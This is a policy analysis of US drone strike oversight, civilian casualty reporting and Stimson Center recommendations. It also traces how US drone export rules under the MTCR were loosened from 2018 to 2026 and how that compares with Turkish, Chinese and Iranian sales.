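The public cannot be sure whether American strikes on al-Qaeda in Yemen have resumed. Sterman (2026), in *Is the U.S. Conducting Air Strikes Against Al Qaeda in Yemen?*, examines reports of new American drone strikes that officials have denied. The White House's account of the use of force in 2025 mentions only strikes on the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of northern Yemen. If the CIA carried out the reported strikes, the Pentagon's casualty report would not cover them.

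### Investigating civilian deaths

The Stimson Center wanted the administration to keep every part of the casualty order. It also asked the administration to better estimate civilian harm before and after strikes, make more use of information from outside groups, and disclose the results to the people affected. When public and official accounts of a strike differed greatly, it wanted the Director of National Intelligence to arrange an independent review and publish the findings.

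These reviews were the plan's closest equivalent to the independent commission that the task force had proposed. The plan did not repeat that proposal or the one to move strikes from the CIA to the military. It called the dispute over which agency should run strikes "unlikely to be resolved in the near term". Reviews of single strikes would probably have been easier to secure than a permanent commission, but they would have covered much less, because a strike that no journalist or aid worker had heard about would not be disputed and so would not be reviewed.

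No administration appears to have set up such reviews, but the military sometimes reconsidered its own findings. It had acknowledged that a strike near El Burr, Somalia, on 1 April 2018 killed a woman and a child. After civil society groups supplied more information, Africa Command re-examined the video, conducted new interviews and concluded in 2025, seven years after the strike, that it had also killed a teenage boy. The Stimson Center had wanted outside evidence to be used in this way.

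The Pentagon made its largest reform after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. Its August 2022 plan set 11 objectives and 133 actions for preventing and investigating civilian harm, and the Pentagon set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. The second Trump administration then cut the programme. Thairath Online, citing the centre's annual report, says the centre's permanent staff fell from 40 to nine by the end of the 2025 fiscal year.

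In May 2026 the DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that the department had made some progress but had not fully met any of the 11 objectives. The Intercept (2026) quotes Bryant, a former official who lost his job after exposing efforts to close the programme, as calling the report "completely whitewashed". Bryant said that 90 percent of the programme's posts had gone. The centre's staffing figures suggest that he was right about the scale of the cuts, which slow implementation alone cannot explain.

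The Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, still assesses some civilian casualty cases. Its *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* found that three strikes in Yemen in April 2025 killed 153 civilians and injured 243. The year before, the department had counted two civilians killed worldwide. The Yemen strikes were part of an open campaign against the Houthis, unlike the secret strikes on al-Qaeda that first concerned the task force.

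The figures are also inconsistent. For a strike near Saada, the table gives 68 dead and 47 injured, but the text gives 47 dead and 68 injured. If the text is right, the total is 132 dead and 264 injured. Investigators did not interview witnesses or visit the sites of any of the three strikes, and the department decided against payments in each case. It was still assessing 15 other incidents in Yemen.

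### Whether the strikes work

The Stimson Center repeated the task force's call for a strategic review of the strikes and also asked the government to disclose how it measured success. No administration since then appears to have published such a review.

*Analyzing the Impacts of Targeted Killing* reports estimates that civilians may have made up more than 20 percent of those killed from 2002 to 2012, but only 3.5 to 4.4 percent from 2013 to 2021. The timing of the drop fits the introduction of Obama's rules, though the locations and targets of the strikes also changed. The study found that strikes generally caused resentment, but it found no evidence that this resentment increased terrorist recruitment. This weakens the support for one of the main strategic fears in Stimson's work, but it does not show that the strikes made the United States safer.

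Loucks contrasts the strikes with the roughly $80 million a year in counterterrorism aid that he oversaw in East Africa. Each project needed agreed measures of success before it received money, and it could lose funding for poor results or late reports. The government cannot disclose as much about military operations as about aid projects, but it could choose measures in advance and publish general results later.

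### The tasks for Congress

The Stimson Center asked Congress to:

1. hold public hearings and arrange briefings on drone law and practice, including investigations after strikes;
2. publish an annual report on its own oversight of drone operations outside war zones;
3. publish the amount it spent on those operations each year;
4. request a study of the resources devoted to investigating civilian casualties;
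5. require reports on the legal basis for force and on civilian casualties that covered the CIA as well as the military.

The fifth request would have reduced the harm from leaving strikes with the CIA, because the CIA and the Pentagon would have had to report the same things. Congress instead strengthened its control of the Pentagon. In the next annual defence act, it required the military to publish its casualty report unless the defence secretary certified that publication would threaten national security. Congress later made the civilian protection centre a legal requirement. There is little sign that it took up the requests for annual reports on its own oversight and spending.

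The Pentagon has since delivered the casualty report months after its 1 May deadline. The report for 2023 arrived in December 2024, the next in July 2025 and the one for 2025 on 10 August 2026. The law requires publication at the same time as delivery to Congress, but Zahn (2026), in *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps*, dates the public release to late August. Loucks suggests that Congress make some funding depend on the reports. Without such a penalty, the legal duty has produced reports, but late, and it did not prevent the cuts to the protection centre.

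### The 2021 turn against the programme

Stohl and Dick changed their approach under Biden. The 2018 plan had mostly covered how the government could run the strikes better. *A New Agenda for US Drone Policy and the Use of Lethal Force*, which the Stimson Center launched on 29 April 2021, questioned the "war-based approach" to counterterrorism itself. It described a programme whose operations were hidden, which harmed civilians and which had "no discernible endgame".

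In Defense One, Stohl and Dick (2021) urged Biden to adopt a narrower strategy that weighed terrorism against other threats, rather than revive Obama's approach. In The Hill, they also asked Congress to require a working system of condolence payments for bereaved families and the release of legal opinions.

Biden's 2022 rules largely revived the Obama approach. The Stimson Center had wanted something close to that in 2018, but Stohl and Dick now opposed it. In defence of Biden's choice, *The Biden Drone Playbook* argued that rules designed for rare strikes might suit the 2020s better than they had suited 2013, because the United States had left Afghanistan and the terrorist threat had fallen.

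The *New Agenda* report also warned that the use of force was spreading to new places and to people with little connection to the attacks of 2001. In September 2025 the US military began striking boats in the Caribbean and eastern Pacific that it said belonged to drug traffickers. By September 2026 it had killed at least 221 people in at least 66 strikes, according to Loucks. To justify the strikes, the White House cited the president's constitutional powers and self-defence and did not rely on the 2001 authorisation.

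The Pentagon counted no civilian casualties in the boat strikes of 2025. Sara Jacobs, a member of the House Armed Services Committee, said defence officials had told her they did not need to identify the people on board, only to connect them to a cartel designated as terrorist or to one of its affiliates. Loucks argues that the count of zero reflects how the government classified the dead rather than who they were. US Southern Command, which runs the campaign, refused to release its measures of effectiveness, and inspectors had to count the strikes from news reports.

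## The 2018 action plan on exports, shared intelligence and international standards

The action plan's other six recommendations concerned foreign forces that buy American drones or use intelligence from those drones in their own strikes. The Stimson Center wanted the United States to sell drones cautiously and to agree with other governments on how buyers should use them. The United States has since made exports much easier. The governments that set out to write international standards do not appear to have finished them.

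### How the MTCR limits drone sales

The main international limit on drone exports is the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which the United States and six other countries set up in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. Its members later extended it to missiles that could deliver chemical and biological weapons. The 35 members apply its guidelines voluntarily, through their own laws. The guidelines cover both armed and unarmed drones because a large drone could carry a warhead much as a cruise missile does.

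The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) explains the two categories of controlled goods. Category I includes any complete drone that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. Members should have "a strong presumption to deny" such a sale, but they may approve one on "rare occasions" if the buyer's government makes binding promises, such as not to pass the drone on without permission. They may never export factories that make these drones. Category II includes drones that can fly 300 km but carry less, and members have more freedom to sell them.

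The MQ-9 Reaper, made by General Atomics, can carry about 1,700 kg and fly about 1,850 km, which puts it well inside Category I. Its predecessor, the MQ-1 Predator, could fly about 1,200 km but carried only about 200 kg, so it fell into Category II. Yet the United States used both to fire Hellfire missiles in strikes outside war zones. The threshold is a rough test of whether a drone could deliver a nuclear weapon, so it is a poor guide to whether a drone can carry out targeted killings.

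### The task force's export proposals

The 2014 task force wanted finer distinctions than payload and range. It first asked the government to study the market, including whether the presumption of denial had slowed the spread of large drones or had helped foreign manufacturers by keeping American competitors out. The project's export working group also put market research first in its list of possible recommendations (Stimson Center, 2015).

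The Stimson Center task force would have kept the presumption but told officials what could outweigh it: the security risks and benefits of the buyer's intended use, the drone's characteristics or modifications, and the benefit to American industry and technology. Officials would also have considered features such as speed, radar visibility, surveillance equipment and the ability to fly in swarms. This might have meant more scrutiny for small, stealthy drones and less for large, slow cargo drones.

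The task force suggested severe restrictions on exporting armed drones, partly because few other countries sold them. That reason soon became outdated as Turkey and China became major sellers. The task force also suggested that companies export drone services, so that a foreign government could benefit from a drone without owning or controlling it.

### The 2015 and 2018 export policies

The U.S. State Department's *U.S. Export Policy for Military Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2015) set four "principles for proper use". Buyers had to follow international law, use force only with a lawful basis, and refrain from unlawful surveillance or force against their own people. Where appropriate, they had to train operators to reduce the risk of unintended harm.

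According to the Stimson Center, Stohl said journalists had wrongly expected the policy to greatly increase exports. She also noted that it set stronger requirements for foreign governments than the US government set for itself. A year later, her report card gave the administration a C for export reform.

The Trump administration replaced the policy in April 2018. The Stimson Center identified three main changes:

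- Manufacturers could negotiate sales of armed drones directly with foreign governments.
- Unarmed drones with laser designators no longer received special scrutiny. A designator marks a target so that a missile from another aircraft can hit it, which means that an "unarmed" drone can still be part of a strike.
- Enhanced end-use monitoring, with stricter checks on how buyers secure and account for equipment, became optional.

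The new policy kept the principles for proper use, case-by-case decisions and the commitment to the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), but much of the policy remained secret. The administration said the change would support American manufacturers and allies who needed drones to share the burden of defence.

### Conditions for buyers

The Stimson Center asked the administration to consult Congress, industry and allies before it changed export policy again, and to consider how any change would affect work on international standards. It also recommended that buyers keep giving written assurances about how they would use the drones. Before a sale, it said, officials should check a buyer's human rights record and ability to comply with the law. They should then monitor how the drones were used and take corrective action if they found violations. It also recommended that the United States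 share what it had learned about avoiding civilian deaths, including common errors in intelligence and communications.

The Stimson Center wanted the government to go beyond restoring the 2015 policy and monitor both whether drones were secure and whom they killed. Enhanced monitoring can show that a drone is still in its hangar and that nobody has copied its parts, but it is much less likely to show whom the drone has killed.

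### Intelligence for other countries' strikes

The United States can help a foreign force kill someone without selling it a drone. It can use its own drones to send the force live video, intercepted signals and the target's exact location, and the force then carries out the strike with its own weapons. The Stimson Center thought debate over American strikes had drawn attention away from this growing practice.

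The 2013 strike rules had required American forces to be nearly certain that no civilians would be hurt, but no public rule held partners to that standard when they used American drone video to carry out a strike. It was also unclear how partners decided who was a combatant, or whether anyone reviewed their targets. Governments that bought American drones had to promise to follow international law, but it was not publicly known whether governments that received video from them had to make the same promise.

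Washington also lacked clear lines of responsibility. The Director of National Intelligence oversees the release of national intelligence to foreigners, and the defence secretary oversees the release of classified military information. Both generally deferred to the National Security Council when the intelligence would support a lethal strike, but the process for these decisions was unclear. If something went wrong, the United States might have had nobody on the ground to investigate.

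The Stimson Center's last three recommendations addressed this gap. The two officials would write rules for sharing intelligence that supports lethal action. Partners would have to give credible assurances beforehand, and agencies would regularly check whether they were still reliable. The government would then declassify as much of the guidance as it could without exposing intelligence sources.

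These requests were modest, since they left the government free to share intelligence with whomever it trusted. But the value of assurances depends on how well they can be checked, and the Stimson Center did not say how to investigate strikes in places that Americans could not reach. The government does not appear to have published such rules.

### The joint declaration

In October 2016 the United States and other countries issued a one-page declaration on the export and later use of armed drones. Its five general principles included following international law and being open about exports. The Stimson Center later counted 53 signatories. Governments planned to agree on more detailed standards, beginning with a meeting in spring 2017.

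Stohl, who had given the administration a D for international norms eight months earlier, called the declaration "laudable" but said it did not go far enough to make the standards meaningful. The Stimson Center's *Rachel Stohl quoted in Drone Wars UK* quotes her as saying that many people feared it would be "a blank check" for future exports and use.

The Trump administration attended early meetings in 2017, then paused to decide whether to continue leading the work, and chose to stay. A core group of Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States drafted the standards, with Israel and Turkey as observers. China, already a major exporter, did not take part.

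Governments inside and outside the group worried that the standards would give the trade a "veneer of oversight" without controlling it. The Stimson Center criticised the process as closed and said it had largely ignored other views. A small group could draft faster than 53 governments, but it needed the others to accept its work. A standard that China ignored would do little to restrain the market.

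The group had not decided whether the finished standards would go in the MTCR, the Arms Trade Treaty or the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which states coordinate controls on conventional arms and sensitive technology. None of the three has worldwide membership, a point made in a 2020 paper from GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva. The Arms Trade Treaty became a less plausible option in 2019, when the Trump administration renounced the US signature.

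The drafters do not appear to have published final standards. The declaration still had some use as a precedent, as Article 36 (2020), a British disarmament group, cited it as evidence that more than fifty states considered armed drones important enough for a separate agreement. PAX's *Outcome report Geneva Informal Roundtable Meeting on Military Drones in Africa* (2023) records an observation that work on regulating armed drones seemed to have stalled in multilateral institutions.

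### How Washington loosened the MTCR

In 2017 the United States proposed looser drone rules to the other members of the MTCR, and in March 2018 it suggested moving some slower drones from Category I to Category II. Such changes require consensus, and some members would not agree.

On 24 July 2020 the Trump administration announced that it would unilaterally treat a selected group of Category I drones that could not exceed 800 km/h as Category II, which removed the presumption that their export would be denied. The Reaper cruises at less than half that speed. Christopher Ford, then an assistant secretary of state, called the change a "modest adjustment" in New Paradigms Forum's *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports Under the MTCR*. He said the United States would not let consensus rules hold its interests "hostage" forever.

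Industry had lobbied hard for the change. POGO, a watchdog group, cites a finding that General Atomics' drone division spent at least $270,000 lobbying on the MTCR's drone guidelines between April and June 2020. The Lincoln Daily News reported that officials had told General Atomics and Northrop Grumman of their plans before the announcement. The administration consulted industry and allies, as the Stimson Center had asked, but overrode the allies who objected.

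Stohl opposed the change before and after the announcement. In Responsible Statecraft, she contrasted it with the broad study that the 2014 task force had recommended and said the administration cared only about the perceived economic benefits. In the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*, she said the decision "undermines a global regime" and would let others ignore restraints. The Washington Times (2020) quoted her complaint that the administration was ignoring buyers' human rights records and past misuse of weapons.

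Her most practical objection, which appeared in a news report reposted by SD Québec (2021), was that "a presumption of denial is not a 'no'". The presumption meant that officials had to work harder to justify a sale. The United States had sold Category I drones to Britain, France, Germany and Italy, but the presumption was a much bigger obstacle for governments it trusted less, such as the United Arab Emirates.

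President Biden kept the 2020 policy. In January 2025, shortly before he left office, his administration announced a classified memorandum that gave officials more flexibility over some drones and space rockets, according to Defense Daily's *Biden Memo Offers More Flexibility for Launch Vehicles, UAS*. CSIS's *Revising Missile Controls Is Necessary to Help Allies* argued that the new guidance is good for nuclear non-proliferation because allies with strong conventional weapons have less reason to seek nuclear ones. This reasoning reverses one of the assumptions behind the MTCR.

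The second Trump administration went further. In April 2025 the White House ordered officials to re-evaluate the MTCR's restrictions on Category I goods and consider supplying those goods to certain partners. On 15 September the State Department announced that it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of manned fighter aircraft. Kuramitsu (2025), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, quotes an official who said the aim was to make the United States "the premier drone provider" rather than leave that position to Turkey and China. The department still promised to judge each sale individually and to consider proliferation.

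In February 2026, the White House's *Establishing an America First Arms Transfer Strategy* sought to speed up arms sales in general. It also directed agencies to look for ways to streamline enhanced end-use monitoring, according to Fox News' *Trump overhauls US arms sales to favor key allies*. Abramson and Klare (2026) note in *New Trump Strategy Promotes U.S. Arms Industry* that the strategy did not mention human rights.

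The Commerce Department separately eased controls on civilian drones in January and August. The August rule raised one threshold for national security controls from 30 minutes of flight to three hours, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Further Eases Export Controls for Drones* (2026). It kept controls on military buyers and uses, so it matters much less for armed drones than the State Department's decision.

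Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that loosening the rules for drones could make it easier to justify loosening them for conventionally armed missiles. He was worried about a decision by all the MTCR's members, but the United States has begun to consider something similar on its own. Its August 2026 defence-industrial strategy left open the possibility of further easing US limits on missile technology exports, according to *США намерены упростить экспортный контроль за вооружениями* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti.

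### Who sells armed drones now

Supporters of easier exports argue that American restraint does not stop other countries from getting drones. The Mitchell Institute (2020), a think tank affiliated with the Air Force Association, wrote that China was exploiting American adherence to the MTCR for commercial and political gain. If an ally buys a Chinese drone, its forces will find it harder to operate with American forces, and Washington will have no say in how they use the drone.

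The sales figures partly support this. Tank, Funaiole and colleagues (2025), in *The Geopolitics of Drone Exports*, cite data ranking Turkey first among drone exporters, followed by China, the United States, Iran and Israel. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates bought armed drones from China when the United States would not sell them Reapers.

But the MTCR explains less of this than industry suggests. Turkey has been a member since 1997. Its best-known drone export, the Bayraktar TB2, carries only about 150 kg, so it is not in Category I, and the presumption of denial would not have stopped an American company from selling a similar drone. The presumption had not applied to the Reaper since 2020 either, yet news reports, including one by Al-Monitor (2025), said that the 2025 change would unlock a Saudi request for more than 100 Reapers. Something other than the MTCR, such as political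 doubts about the buyer, must have been holding up at least some sales.

Udinmwen (2026), in *Most U.S. drone shipments went to Ukraine while Iran's went to Russia*, reports more recent data from SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that tracks arms sales. The United States and Iran accounted for 86 percent of military drone exports. The United States exported the most over the past few years, though a rival overtook it in 2025. This ranking differs from the earlier one, probably because the two sources count different things, such as the number of drones or the number of customers.

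As of September 2025, the United States had not sold or given Ukraine large drones because it feared that Russia would capture the technology. Much of its recent success in exporting drones therefore came from smaller models, which the dispute over Category I barely affects. There is also little sign that the United States has lost influence as an arms supplier overall. It supplied 42 percent of the world's major arms exports in 2021–25, according to SIPRI (2026), and exported 27 percent more than in the previous five years.

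Stohl's argument was more about precedent than market share. In *America Must Update Its Lethal Drone Policy* (The National Interest, 2018), she wrote that the United States influences how allies, partners and "even its enemies" use drones. The best evidence comes from Britain, an ally, which killed one of its own citizens in Syria with a drone in 2015 and claimed self-defence, as the United States had done after killing the American cleric Anwar al-Awlaki in Yemen.

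There is much less evidence that American restraint influences rivals. Turkey and China built up their exports while American rules were comparatively strict, and Iran armed Russia for an open war that has little to do with the American precedent of secret strikes on suspected terrorists. There is also no clear evidence that looser American rules have led everyone else to abandon controls. *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* (Chen, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, reports that in October 2026 China tightened its export controls on some higher-risk drone equipment while easing other controls.

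Stohl's case is stronger on the conditions attached to American sales. The United States can require buyers of its drones to follow the law, accept inspections and consult it about their use, which it cannot do if they buy from China instead. That is the best argument for selling more American drones, but it depends on Washington enforcing the conditions. The administration is looking for ways to reduce monitoring while making sales easier, and so risks giving up much of the influence the sales are supposed to bring.
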